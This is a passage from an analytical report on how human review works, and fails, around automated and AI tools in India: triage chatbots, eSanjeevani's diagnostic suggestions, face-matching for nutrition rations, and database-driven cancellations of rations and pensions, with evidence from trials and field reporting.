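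Jha and colleagues tested the chatbot on 150 cases in each of the three languages. It told the user to seek care in 88.5% of the cases that needed it. It did so in 131 of 135 immediate emergencies but only 108 of 135 same-day cases, and it rated 14 of the immediate emergencies as less urgent than they were. It also raised false alarms in about 13% of the harmless cases. It would be unfair to compare these results with TRACE's, which look worse, because the chatbot's test questions are likely to be clearer than the messages Noora Health's patients send. The researchers generated the questions from patient profiles that experts had written.

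Fixed patterns and symptom matching raised only 103 of the chatbot's 263 alarms. The language model raised the other 160 in a second check, as it wrote its answer. This is some evidence for letting either a rule or a model raise the alarm, at least where no nurse will read the message.

The chatbot has been in a randomised pilot since February 2026. Over 14 days, users sent an average of 1.1 substantive messages each, compared with 0.7 for users of an older scripted version. The pilot measures how much people use the service, so it can't show whether they reached a hospital in time.

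Noora Health could adopt the fixed message for the hours when its nurses are off duty. It lists live support from 7 am to 9 pm, six days a week, so a nurse might not read a midnight flag until morning, when it would be of little use. For the clearest dangers, such as a seizure or heavy bleeding, the service could immediately tell the family to go to hospital and have a nurse call them when the next shift begins. Some families would make an unnecessary journey at night, so the clinicians should limit these automatic messages to symptoms for which waiting is clearly more dangerous than travelling.

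## Sending patients to a doctor, and whether a doctor is there

A nurse's warning, an app's flag or an ASHA's own worry often leads to the same advice to see a doctor. In rural India the average trip is 8.7 km to a primary health centre and 17.6 km to a larger community health centre, according to figures cited in *Diagnostic Concordance of Telemedicine as Compared With Face-to-Face Care* (Verma, Buch and colleagues, 2023). The government built its telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, partly to spare patients that journey. Patients with an internet connection can use it from home, but *Adoption and utilization of India's eSanjeevani national telemedicine service* (Sood, Lal and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 93% of consultations up to September 2023 began at a local health centre with a CHO beside the patient.

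### What the doctor sees and can reject

The community health officer (CHO) examines the patient and decides whether the case needs a doctor, who usually works at a district or sub-district hospital. She then enters the symptoms in a structured form. If she enters a fever, the form asks how long it has lasted and what else is wrong. Medical professionals wrote the fixed rules that determine these questions.

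A machine-learning model then scores possible diagnoses, and the doctor sees the highest-scoring ones in order. *Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for eSanjeevani*, Wadhwani AI's application to MIT Solve for support in about 2023, describes the model as gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Extra rules hold back some results, on the principle that "no output" is better than a wrong one. The doctor has to verify the suggestions before deciding. The software covers only 31 diagnoses, so the doctor must identify any other disease without its help.

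The doctor is free to ignore the list, as the telemedicine rules require. The doctor can question the patient by video, prescribe, send the patient to a hospital, or return the case to the CHO with a reason such as "Inadequate case details". Returning the case rejects the CHO's referral, not the software's suggestion. It is unclear whether a doctor's disagreement with the suggested diagnoses is recorded anywhere, apart from a different diagnosis on the prescription.

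### How often doctors accept the suggestions

The official figures do not resolve this question, and they are not fully reliable. In March 2025 the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Measures taken by the government to use AI* reported 196 million consultations since the software's introduction, 12 million of them aided by an AI-recommended diagnosis. Eleven months later the Press Information Bureau reported 282 million consultations, but its count of patients helped was still 12 million. Either the software suggested no diagnoses in the extra 86 million consultations or, more likely, nobody updated the second number. The 4% share implied by the later figures is therefore unreliable.

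Other accounts credit the software with far more. The Tribune's *AI to cut healthcare workforce burden, boost doctor-patient bond* (2026) described eSanjeevani as "powered by" AI decision support and reported a total of 449 million consultations. More than 100 million of those took place before the software was introduced in spring 2023.

The fullest account of the software's development is a 2025 preprint, *AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani*. The developers started with records of 64 million consultations and extracted about 220,000 that matched a standard medical vocabulary. These contained 29,000 differently worded symptoms, which they reduced to 115 for training the model. By 2025 the form covered 300 symptoms. Clinicians checked the symptoms, the order of the questions and the suggested diagnoses before the software went into use.

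The preprint's abstract credits the software with "enhanced diagnostic precision" but gives no figure. Wadhwani AI itself found that the older records contained inaccurate symptoms and wrong recommendations about which department a patient needed. If the model learned its diagnoses from the same records, it may have learned some of the doctors' mistakes.

Consultation totals cannot show that human review works, because they would be the same if doctors accepted every suggestion, rejected every one or never looked at the list. The examples of what to measure in the developers' early evaluation plans included the number of forms completed, the errors in them and the time they took, but not how often a doctor agreed with the software or which of them was right.

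*Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS)*, a 2026 paper about a different tool in Rajasthan, lists the lack of real-time decision support among eSanjeevani's weaknesses, as if the suggestions did not exist. This fits with the possibility that many doctors rarely see a suggestion, but it is weak evidence, because the paper's consultation total is several years out of date and its account of the software may be too.

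The ministry could find out without giving the consulting doctors extra work. For a sample of consultations, it could compare the suggested diagnoses with the one on the prescription, then have independent doctors review the cases where they differ and some where they agree. eSanjeevani did not use standard diagnostic codes, at least until September 2023, so someone would first have to decide whether terms such as "gastritis" and "acidity" count as the same diagnosis.

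### Seventy-five seconds

The average conversation between doctor and patient on eSanjeevani lasted about 75 seconds in September 2023, according to the government agency that runs the platform. That is close to the 72 seconds per case in the invented example of a doctor who covers ten health centres.

This average excludes the time a doctor spends reading the form and writing the prescription. It also includes many simple complaints, since colds, fevers and headaches were the most common diagnoses. In-person consultations can be rushed too. Verma and colleagues cite a Delhi study in which primary care consultations averaged three minutes and more than a third took less than one minute. Even so, 75 seconds leaves a doctor little time to ask the patient about anything the form did not.

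Longer consultations would need many more doctors. At 75 seconds each, 250,000 consultations a day take about 5,200 hours of doctors' time, and they would take nearly 21,000 hours at five minutes each.

The number of doctors on the service is hard to establish. Open Magazine's *eSanjeevani Crosses 50 Crore Consultations, Expands Specialist Care Through AIIMS* reported 241,923 registered healthcare providers in October 2026, but that figure probably includes the health workers who start the calls. Sood and colleagues counted 29,114 medical practitioners who had given at least one consultation in a year, a threshold low enough to include doctors who rarely use the service.

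### One specialist's hundred requests

*Reimagining India's National Telemedicine Service to improve access to care* (Ghosh Dastidar, Jani and colleagues, 2024) reviews 100 requests received in May 2024 by a gynaecologist who has served on eSanjeevani since May 2022. Fifty-eight were outside his speciality. They included complaints of toothache and knee pain, and 21 of the patients were men.

| What happened to the request | Number |
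|---|---|
| Returned with a blank prescription: wrong speciality | 55 |
| Returned with a blank prescription: too little detail | 11 |
| Sent for an in-person visit, because an emergency was possible | 14 |
| Useful prescription | 20 |

He used his authority as a human reviewer properly when he refused requests. Some consisted of a single word, such as "pain", so a prescription would have been a guess. But refusing did not help the patients. The platform gave him no way to refer a man with a bad knee directly to an orthopaedic surgeon, so the consultation ended and the CHO had to start again. The reviewer also could not see a patient's earlier records or record feedback to help the CHO learn from the mistake.

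These are one specialist's requests, and a general doctor could have treated many of the same patients. But the pattern was stable. In a six-month sample from 2023, 65.6% of his requests were outside his speciality and only 20.9% were both relevant and detailed enough. Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues also cite a separate study that found many referrals to the wrong speciality.

The requests also raise doubts about the software. Its developers designed the form to collect complete symptoms and direct each patient to the right kind of doctor, but more than a year after its introduction, men with toothache were still reaching a gynaecologist. Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues propose building an AI tool to help health workers choose the right specialist, which the existing software was already supposed to do. The CHOs may have skipped the form or chosen a doctor who was free. More than 90% of the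 requests in the 2023 sample were written ones with no call, so the doctor could not ask questions directly.

Some CHOs may also have sent poor referrals to meet targets. Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues cite reports that local authorities set health workers daily referral targets when use of the service fell. A useless referral helps a worker meet the target as much as a necessary one does. If the national total includes blank prescriptions as completed consultations, it would also rise each time a CHO had to send the same patient again.

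### Whether remote doctors reach the same decision

A well-run remote consultation can do much better. In Morbi district, Gujarat, Verma and colleagues had 104 patients at ten rural health centres see one doctor in person and consult another remotely with a community health officer's help. They randomised the order of the two consultations and left 30 to 90 minutes between them. Neither doctor knew what the other had decided. All three doctors were family physicians with more than 30 years' experience.

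The remote doctor made the same diagnosis as the in-person doctor for 77 patients (74%) and chose substantially the same treatment for 83 (80%). With so few patients, the true rate of agreement on diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 82%. Even doctors who see the same patient in person sometimes disagree. In an earlier study of skin complaints that the researchers cite, two dermatologists who did so agreed 83% of the time. The Gujarat study didn't have two doctors see each patient in person, so it can't show how much of the disagreement was due to distance.

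Agreement depended heavily on the complaint. It was 20 out of 21 for high blood pressure and 14 out of 15 for diabetes, where the CHO could supply several earlier readings, but only 3 out of 10 for vague symptoms such as dizziness or general aches. In the most worrying disagreement, the diagnosis from the remote consultation was wrong for a pregnant woman who had pre-eclampsia, the condition Meena's doctors feared, and whose baby was growing too slowly.

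In at least 12 of the 27 cases where the diagnoses differed, the information from the CHO was missing, incomplete or incorrect. The remote doctor accepted the CHO's notes as sufficient in 84 cases and did not speak to anyone. The diagnoses agreed in 71% of those cases and in 81% of the 16 where the doctor did call. More agreement after a call is expected, but this difference could easily be chance.

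The in-person doctors also noted 49 problems that the patients had not come in about, including anaemia, cataract and a possible cancer of the oesophagus. The remote doctor found none of these. The comparison is a little unfair, because the in-person doctors spent more than 20 minutes on each patient, far longer than a busy clinic allows.

The study supports using remote consultation for hard cases, with two reservations. First, most of the researchers work for Intelehealth, which makes the app they used, and the participating doctors judged whether their own decisions matched. Second, the conditions were much better than those in the national service, eSanjeevani. The CHO spent seven minutes on the history and examination, using an app with prompts for what to ask, and the doctor spent another five. The average eSanjeevani conversation is a quarter as long as the doctor's five minutes.

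### Trials that measured patients' health

Matching diagnoses do not make patients healthier unless treatment follows. Two large randomised trials, published in 2019, tested whether blood pressure improves when software guides a health worker and then involves a doctor. Both used older tools that apply fixed clinical rules, so they provide little evidence on how well current AI would diagnose, but they are still useful evidence on what happens after a referral.

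In the SMARThealth India trial, which Peiris and colleagues ran at 18 primary health centres in rural Andhra Pradesh, ASHAs visited adults aged 40 and over with a tablet that calculated their risk of heart disease. People at high risk went on to a doctor, who also had guidance from the software. The centres started using the system at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare periods with and without it. About two in five high-risk people had their blood pressure under control whether or not the system was in use, with no clear difference between the two.

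The mWellcare trial, by Prabhakaran and colleagues, tested software that gave doctors a treatment recommendation after a nurse entered the patient's details. It covered 3,698 patients with high blood pressure or diabetes at 40 community health centres in Haryana and Karnataka. After a year, average systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had fallen by 13.7 points with the software and 12.7 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial found no benefit for blood sugar either.

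The comparison centres in mWellcare had more than ordinary care, including staff training and printed guidance on treatment, and these may have achieved most of what the software could. In Andhra Pradesh, the ASHA's assessment was only the first step. The patient still had to reach a doctor, the doctor had to prescribe, and the patient had to obtain the tablets and keep taking them for months. Better software for the ASHA would not fix problems at these later steps.

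A later version, SMARThealth Pregnancy, gives ASHAs similar guidance for pregnant women with anaemia, high blood pressure or diabetes. Nagraj and colleagues tested it with about 200 women in a pilot randomised trial published in 2023. A pilot of that size can show that a larger trial is practical, but not whether more women with complications get treatment in time.

### Doctors in post and patients who arrive

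Rural India is mainly short of specialist doctors. In March 2021, primary health centres had 4.3% fewer general doctors than the official standard requires, while community health centres had 79.9% fewer specialists, according to government statistics cited by Sood and colleagues. These figures are more than five years old, and national averages hide large local gaps. At the time of Verma and colleagues' study, Morbi's government health service had enough general doctors but only one internal medicine specialist, one paediatrician and no obstetrician for a million people.

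Even when a post is filled, the doctor may not be free to take a call. The hospital doctors who answer calls also have wards, clinics and operations to attend to. The gynaecologist received no extra pay for his telemedicine duty, and patients in his unit waited at least three months for routine surgery. Returning misdirected requests took time away from his hospital work. Sood and colleagues list long waits and the limited availability of doctors among the service's remaining problems. Some states have tried employing doctors who do only telemedicine.

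General doctors are much less scarce than gynaecologists, so it would make sense for them to take calls first. Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues recommend this because they found that every request to the gynaecologist came straight from a health worker, and many were simple enough for a general doctor. Advice on diet in pregnancy, for example, does not require a specialist. A woman with Meena's symptoms needs someone who can get her to a hospital quickly.

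There is very little evidence on how many patients reach a doctor after a referral for an in-person visit. The CHOs in Morbi reported that few people with suspected high blood pressure or diabetes followed their advice to visit a primary health centre, but nobody counted how many did. Up to September 2023, eSanjeevani could not reliably link records of the same patient, so it could not show whether someone sent to hospital had arrived. The gynaecologist could not find out what happened to the 14 patients he referred for an in-person visit.

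Completing treatment locally seems to help. In Jharkhand, 88% of surveyed patients said they got their medicines at the health centre where they had spoken to the doctor. That figure is self-reported, and Intelehealth co-wrote this report too. But the reasoning is the same as in Delhi's TB screening, where staff collected samples on the spot. For patients who must travel, the receiving hospital could record each arrival under the original consultation number, and the CHO could phone anyone who had not arrived within a day or two.

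### When the cases outnumber the doctors' hours

Programme managers can work out in advance whether doctors will have time for the reviews a programme promises. In a hypothetical district, 100 CHOs each send eight cases a day to a doctor, and each case takes six minutes to review. The 800 cases need 80 hours of doctors' time. If only 60 hours are available, 200 cases go unreviewed that day.

If those cases stay in the queue, it grows by 200 every day. After a six-day week 1,200 people are waiting, and after four weeks 4,800 are, so a new patient has to wait eight working days. In practice the queue would not get that long, because people give up or pay a private practitioner. The backlog might then look stable to the district office even though one patient in four never reached a doctor.

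The simplest improvement is to change the order in which doctors see patients. Suppose 80 of the 800 patients need a doctor the same day. If the doctors take cases as they come, about 20 of these 80 will not see one. If the CHOs instead mark the 160 most worrying cases as urgent and those go first, the doctors can see all 160 in 16 hours. If the CHOs choose well, few of the 80 will be left waiting. The other patients still face a shortage, because sorting doesn't give the doctors more time.

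A district can close the gap in other ways. The table is based on three assumptions. Doctors do not sort cases by urgency, so that the effect of each change is visible. A higher cut-off removes a quarter of the cases but keeps 90% of the urgent ones. Nurses spend four minutes on each case and resolve 40% of them, including four urgent ones by mistake.

| Response | Cases doctors review per day | Doctor-hours | Urgent cases reviewed that day, out of 80 |
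|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Higher cut-off | 600 | 60 | 72 |
| Nurse reviews first | 480 | 48 | 76 |
| Doctor spends 4.5 minutes per case | 800 | 60 | 80 |

Raising the cut-off costs nothing and drops fewer urgent cases than an unsorted queue, as long as the score predicts urgency better than chance. A useless score would drop them at the same rate as the queue. But the eight urgent patients below the new cut-off go home thinking they are well, while patients in a queue know they are waiting. A "refer anyway" button for CHOs would reduce this risk.

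The nurse tier leaves the doctors with 12 hours to spare but needs about 53 hours of nursing time a day, or nine nurses each working six hours a day on it. It might also achieve less than the table suggests, because most CHOs are already nurses and a second nurse reading the same form would add little. She would need more training than the CHO, or time to call back and ask for missing information. A nurse who did this could also have caught most of the gynaecologist's 66 blank prescriptions. If a quarter of the district's cases went to the wrong doctor and each took two minutes to return, the doctors would spend nearly seven hours a day returning them.

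Shorter reviews look best in the table only because it counts the cases doctors see, not the ones they get right. If rushing made doctors miss more than four extra urgent cases out of 80, the nurse tier would be better, and if they missed more than eight extra, the higher cut-off would be better too. Four and a half minutes may be safe when the CHO has taken a good history, since the remote doctor in Gujarat averaged five. A 75-second review is much harder to defend. At that speed the 800 cases would take less than 17 hours, and on paper the district would have more than three times as many doctors as it needed.

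For most districts the best course is probably to start sorting patients by urgency immediately, then add a first tier of general doctors, or specially trained nurses where general doctors are not available. Even a full 80 hours would leave some waiting, because patients do not arrive evenly through the day. They could queue in the morning and doctors could still be idle in the afternoon. The district would need some spare hours, or doctors whose shifts follow the CHOs' busiest times.

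## Correcting a wrong refusal of food, pensions or other benefits

Automated welfare decisions often take effect at once, whereas patients in a district with too few doctors wait for a decision. A family wrongly refused benefits goes without food or money until someone reverses the refusal. The human safeguard is therefore either an exception procedure on the spot or an appeal afterwards.

### Face matching for nutrition rations

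Anganwadi workers keep their records in a government app, the Poshan Tracker. On 30 May 2025, the Ministry of Women and Child Development ordered states to match faces in the app when they hand out take-home rations (The News Minute, *Facial recognition on Poshan app*). The check became compulsory for pregnant women and new mothers on 1 July (Down To Earth, *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*) and for new registrations on 1 August (Eastern Mirror, 2025).

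A woman has to pass two checks. She first confirms her Aadhaar, the national identity number linked to a person's photograph and fingerprints, by reading out a one-time password sent to the phone registered with it. Then, at each distribution, the worker photographs her and the app compares the photo with an older one. For children up to six, the app checks the face of a parent or guardian. ANI explained that the Aadhaar records of children under five contain no biometric data.

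Face-matching software generally turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It reports a match if the similarity is above a cut-off. A higher cut-off stops more impostors but also turns away more women who are who they say they are.

It is unclear how strict the Poshan Tracker's face matching is, or whether anyone tested it on pregnant women before the launch. For *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, Rizwan (2026) had a researcher inspect the app, who found that it contains Google's ML Kit. ML Kit detects that a picture contains a face but, as Google replied, cannot identify anyone, so Rizwan goes too far in concluding that a Google algorithm decides who eats. Another program must compare the faces, probably on a remote server, since the ministry mentions encrypting face-verification requests in transit.

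Pregnancy can change a woman's weight, complexion and hair, and the reference photograph may be years old. Renu, a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand, did not match a photograph taken when she was 18. In the invented case from the health programmes, Meena's puffy face could make the scan fail when she most needed care. The password also causes problems. Renu's husband had the registered phone at a building site in Delhi. In *Benefits denied at Anganwadis due to technical malfunctions*, a worker in Karnataka told Shivashankar that many people feared fraud if they shared a password.

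After a failed match, the worker can try again. One worker asked a woman to pull her scarf over her head, as she had worn it in the stored photograph, according to BOOM's *When a Face Scan Decides Who Eats and Who Keeps Their Job*. Neelam, a worker in Bihar, has women wipe off sweat or lipstick, and moves closer to the doorway for a stronger phone signal. Scanning takes her more than four hours a day in the weeks when she has to do it. If the scan keeps failing, she has no authority to issue the ration, even to a neighbour she knows well.

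Some workers make exceptions to the rule. Shyamla Devi, in Jharkhand, had instructions to remove at least four children from her list because their mothers' records kept failing. The children still come, and she feeds them from whatever the centre has.

Correcting the record takes much longer than a scan. Preeti, a pregnant and anaemic woman in Bihar, had gone four months without rations by November 2025. She twice travelled four kilometres to the block office to update her photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down. Her baby was born in December, and her name was still missing when Rizwan's report appeared in March 2026. She had not complained because she did not know whom to approach. The Ministry of Women and Child Development has a helpline, but neither she nor the other excluded women had heard of it. The ministry's *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025) describes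 it as a line for anganwadi workers' complaints.

In that reply to Parliament, the ministry also said it had advised states to stop using paper registers. That removes the simplest fallback for a failed match, and the ministry offered no other in its reply.

### What the official figures show

Deccan Herald reported in *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take-home ration scheme* that 52.68% of those eligible had received rations through face matching by December 2025. But the counts behind this figure are 27.9 million recipients out of 47.3 million eligible people, which is 59%. The newspaper describes all of them as children, while Rizwan includes pregnant women and mothers.

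The figures cannot support Rizwan's description of the remainder, nearly half by the official percentage, as "locked out". About 19.4 million people had not received a ration through the system, and 2.2 million of them had not finished their documents. Of the other 17.2 million, some failed the scan, but others may have stayed away or come to a centre that had no food. Many centres in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months, yet women still had to come for a scan to stay on the list.

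The number of eligible people also fell by 1.8 million between August and December, from the 49.1 million ANI reported. Children who turned six would have left the list anyway, so deletions after failed scans may explain only part of the fall. The ministry could settle this by publishing how many scans fail and how many people leave without food.

The interviews are better evidence that eligible women lose rations than of how many do. Rizwan spoke to more than 15 workers in three states. At Neelam's centre alone, three pregnant women and five nursing mothers had lost their places because their faces no longer matched. Rizwan's estimate of more than a million exclusions nationally assumes that one centre in ten has excluded as many women as Neelam's, which nobody has checked.

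Workers also said that supervisors wanted the dashboard to show 100% completion and often told them to drop three or four women per centre who kept failing and enrol others who could pass. If this is common, the success rate could rise because the app is working better or because the women it fails are no longer counted.

### The 2026 relaxation

Nearly 10,000 anganwadi workers protested in Karnataka in December 2025, and a delegation met ministry officials in Delhi, who promised to accept other identity documents. On 11 February 2026 an update to the app let workers upload a voter card, bank passbook, passport or ration card for a pregnant or nursing woman. Her name goes onto the system only after the worker's supervisor approves the document.

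This helps women who have no usable Aadhaar or no access to the registered phone. It does not let the worker serve a woman whose face scan fails on distribution day, and Rizwan reports that she still has to pass face recognition. It might work better if the worker took a new photograph when a scan failed and the app used it for later scans. The relaxation also leaves out older children. A second investigation, carried by the Pulitzer Center, found that children aged three to six were losing their places when the app could not match their mothers' faces.

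### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

Face recognition checks whether the person at the counter is the one on the list, while Telangana officials use Samagra Vedika to judge whether a household should be on the list at all. It combines records from several government databases into one profile of each person, which officials can compare with the rules for a benefit. Owning a car, for example, suggests that a family is too well off for subsidised grain.

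Such a program has to match records belonging to the same person, often without a shared identity number. Suppose the ration list includes Mohammed Ali of Nagar Colony, and the vehicle register has a taxi under Md. Ali of Nagar Colony Road. The program can only estimate from the names, addresses and other details how likely they are to be the same man. If it matches them wrongly, a poor family is recorded as owning a taxi. In a similar case, Maher Bee lost her subsidised grain because the algorithm tagged her family as car owners, although they had no car, according to an Al Jazeera investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center.

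The ration dealer could not overrule the cancellation. Families learned that their cards were invalid only when the shop turned them away, according to a court petition described in The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown*.

Officials could later correct a wrong record, but some deferred to the software. *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, by The Reporters' Collective, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a poor widow who had by then waited more than seven years for her rations. Officials trusted the algorithm over her, and once they accepted that it was wrong, they gave a different reason for refusing her. This automation bias is especially damaging to claimants because the official who defers to the software also hears the appeal.

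The activist S Q Masood challenged the cancellations in court. The state's High Court dismissed the case, but in April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to carry out field verification of all 1.9 million cancelled cards (Supreme Court of India, 2022). The order also described the complaint that card holders had been given no hearing. The court told the state that it "cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, 2022).

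The court had heard that officials considered 17 parameters before they cancelled a card. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reported that it told them to deal quickly with any card holder who complained. A long list of parameters gives little protection if they all come from databases, because the entries can be wrong. An official who visits the house can find errors that don't show on a screen, such as a record of a car that isn't there.

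The Reporters' Collective puts the number of people wrongly denied food at more than 15,000. Counting one card per person, that is under 1% of the cancelled cards. But it is unclear how many of those cards officials re-examined, and some families would have been hard to find after several years, so the figure is better read as a minimum than as an error rate.

Not all 1.9 million cancellations should be attributed to the software. The state cancelled one woman's card in 2016 on the ground that she had not collected rations for six months. Such a rule needs no AI, but it can compound a machine's error, because a family that a fingerprint scanner keeps rejecting will also seem, in the records, to have chosen not to collect its grain.

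Checking the cards after they were cancelled was a large job. In Medchal district alone, officials deleted 95,040 cards, according to a fact-check by Parasa. If an inspector could visit 15 households a day, checking them all would take more than 6,300 days of work, or about a year for 25 inspectors. Visits before the cancellations would have taken just as long, but the families would have kept their grain in the meantime.

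Telangana defends the system as a way to stop corruption. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in its information technology department, told Al Jazeera that in-person verification had depended on officials' discretion and that they had misused it. He called Samagra Vedika "transparent and accountable". His concern about discretion is reasonable, since an inspector who can strike a family off can also demand a bribe not to. But his description of the system is hard to accept when families learned of a decision from a shopkeeper. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) found the system so opaque that even investigating its effects was extremely difficult.

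The state continued to use the technology, applying it to new ration card applications in January 2024, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). A wrong match is harder to notice in new applications because the family has no existing card to lose.

### Living pensioners recorded as dead in Haryana

Haryana gives each family an eight-digit number, the Parivar Pehchan Patra or family ID, and links several databases to it. Since 2020 the state has used the family ID database to decide who qualifies for benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center, one of these is a pension, then ₹2,750 a month, for people aged 60 and over whose combined income with their spouse is no more than ₹300,000 a year.

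In 2022 the pension of Dhuli Chand, who was 102, stopped because the database recorded him as dead. The state did not have to prove his death first, and it was left to him to show that he was alive. Six months later, in September, he dressed as a bridegroom and rode a chariot through Rohtak to see the officials, with a band and a placard announcing that he was still alive. He had missed about ₹16,500 by then. The Star's *Thousands in India go to great lengths to prove they are alive* (2024) retold the story.

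The Reporters' Collective stresses that his case was not isolated, and the state's figures support this. In a written answer to the Haryana Assembly (2023), the chief minister reported that the state had stopped 104,655 old-age, disability, widows' and other pensions between the start of 2022 and 18 February 2023 because of the family database. It had restored 67,614 of them after re-verification.

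Nearly two-thirds of the stopped pensions were restored after a re-check. If each restored pension had been stopped by mistake, the precision of the stoppages was at most 35%, lower than that of the invented pregnancy app. A few pensioners may have become eligible again after their pensions were stopped. But some of the 37,041 people whose pensions stayed stopped may also have been eligible but unable to get a re-check.

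The chief minister defended the state by saying it had acted on information that beneficiaries themselves had entered in the database. This could explain a wrong income or date of birth, but it is a poor explanation for a living pensioner being recorded as dead, because the pensioner is unlikely to have entered that.

Haryana also used the database to stop far more ration cards than pensions. In December 2022 it discontinued the cards of 960,235 families after checking what they had declared, and it re-verified families who asked, according to the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023). A family that did not know it could ask, or could not spend a day at a government office, would have had no review.

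The pensions Haryana started using its family ID database are a good argument for the system. The state told the Haryana Assembly (2023) that between July 2022 and mid-March 2023 it granted 39,175 old-age pensions without waiting for applications, after asking each person for consent. Before the family ID, applicants had to produce documents such as a voter card or driving licence. A mistake here does little harm, because an official speaks to the person before the pension starts. Haryana could also have had an official speak to people before it stopped their pensions.

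Pulitzer Center's *Companies Gain, Elders Lose* describes how neighbouring Rajasthan struck off pensioners as dead or absent, and how some died while waiting for a correction.

### The randomised study of ration checks in Jharkhand

These cases show what a wrong refusal does to a family, but not whether strict checks do more good than harm overall. The best evidence on that comes from a study of fingerprint checks in Jharkhand's ration shops. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran it with the state government from 2016 and summarise it in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (2022).

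The state randomly chose which of 132 blocks in ten districts would get fingerprint machines first. The researchers surveyed more than 14,000 households and compared what each household received with official records to measure leakage, the gap between the value people were entitled to and the value they got.

The machines alone did not reduce leakage, which stayed at about 20% in both groups. A fingerprint check can stop someone from collecting another family's grain, but a dealer can still scan the right finger and hand over too little. People also made more wasted trips to the shop, and those who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, about 23% of beneficiaries when the machines arrived, lost about 10% of their benefits.

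In July 2017 the state added a second step, called reconciliation, in which it sent each dealer only as much grain as he needed according to the machine's records. A dealer who was supposed to hand out 100 kg a month but had recorded only 70 kg would receive 70 kg. The value of the rice and wheat the government sent out fell by 31% in the first month.

For every ₹100 of grain the state had previously sent, it sent ₹31 less. About ₹22 of that cut was a reduction in leakage, and ₹9 was a reduction in the food that entitled families received. The chance that a household received no rice or wheat rose by ten percentage points. Dealers and families complained, and the state suspended the policy.

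Part of the damage came from the state's decision to count all the grain that the machines had shown as undistributed over the previous eight to ten months as if the dealers still had it. Many dealers had probably sold it or let it spoil, so they ran out of grain. The researchers estimate that starting the count from zero would have avoided the increase in exclusion but reduced leakage by less. The state later resumed reconciliation, with checks every month or two.

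In the published version, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar conclude that corruption fell but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and several co-authors object that a short-lived episode of reconciliation does not change their verdict of "pain without gain". The two sides disagree mostly about reconciliation, the second step. Both found costs and no clear gain from the fingerprint check alone, which the lottery tested most directly. The effects of reconciliation are less certain because all the blocks started it together.

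The study involved no modern AI, but fingerprint machines and face-matching apps both compare a new measurement with a stored one and turn a similarity score into a yes or no. The rules for people who get a no then determine what the family loses. The anganwadi programme has also moved towards reconciliation. Rizwan saw a message in which a supervisor warned that the next month's supplies for children aged three to six would depend on how many of them had passed the face check. In Jharkhand, a similar rule made families bear the loss from failed checks.

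The study's figures do not apply to current face checks, because face and fingerprint checks fail for different reasons and more than 98% of Jharkhand's beneficiaries have since linked their Aadhaar. The study is also of little use for assessing Samagra Vedika, because a better identity check does not make a judgement about who is poor more accurate.

### Do strict checks prevent fraud?

The ministry uses face matching to ensure that rations reach only the people registered for them. This is a fair aim, since theft also deprives mothers of food, and identity checks have reduced theft elsewhere. Barnwal's 2019 study of cooking-gas subsidies, which Muralidharan and colleagues review, found that household purchases fell by 11–14% where the government began paying the subsidy through Aadhaar-linked accounts. When the government dropped the reform, the black-market price of fuel fell, which is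 consistent with a renewed supply of stolen gas.

Supporters can also point out that Aadhaar is often not the main obstacle. In a 2019 national survey, 1.5% of people reported losing rations because of Aadhaar problems and 3.2% for other reasons. Of those who had been denied some service because of an Aadhaar problem, 67% were still satisfied with Aadhaar. But Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that even a 2% exclusion rate affects more than 20 million people.

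The ministry has published no count of the fraud that face matching has prevented in nutrition rations. The economist Reetika Khera told Rizwan that there is no rigorous evidence of how much anyone was stealing. Without that evidence, a fall in the number of rations could mean less theft or more women going hungry, and an official dashboard would show the same saving in either case.

The share of refusals that are wrong depends on how common fraud is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people come for rations and 20 of them are impostors. A face check stops 18 of the impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 genuine claimants, or 49 people. Of the 67 people it turns away, 73% are entitled to the food. At these error rates, most refusals would be wrong unless impostors made up more than about 5% of the queue.

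Andhra Pradesh shows that a government can cut theft without refusing everyone who fails a scan. The state introduced biometric smartcards for a rural jobs scheme and pensions, and Muralidharan and colleagues tested them in another large randomised trial. Leakage fell by 41% in the jobs scheme and by 49% in pensions, and the researchers found no evidence of exclusion. The state never made the card compulsory, and it let officials pay people whose cards or fingerprints failed. The researchers think these choices mattered more than the technology. That is a judgement, because the two states also differed in which benefits they checked and how fast they introduced the checks.

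### Comparing the safeguards

**Serve first and investigate later** suits food best, because a payment cannot make up for a month of missed meals. In the example of 1,000 people, the worker would give rations to all 67 who failed the scan. If a ration were worth ₹300, the 18 impostors would cost the state ₹5,400. Checking all 67 people afterwards would take about 34 hours, at half an hour each. This work should shrink after the first month if the worker takes a new photograph of each genuine claimant. However, impostors may come more often once they learn that a failed scan still gets them food.

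**A second means of identification** costs the state less, but it must not fail for the same people. Jharkhand's fallback was a password sent by phone, which was of little use to those who had no phone. A paper document is usually better. Several rules from 2026 follow this idea:

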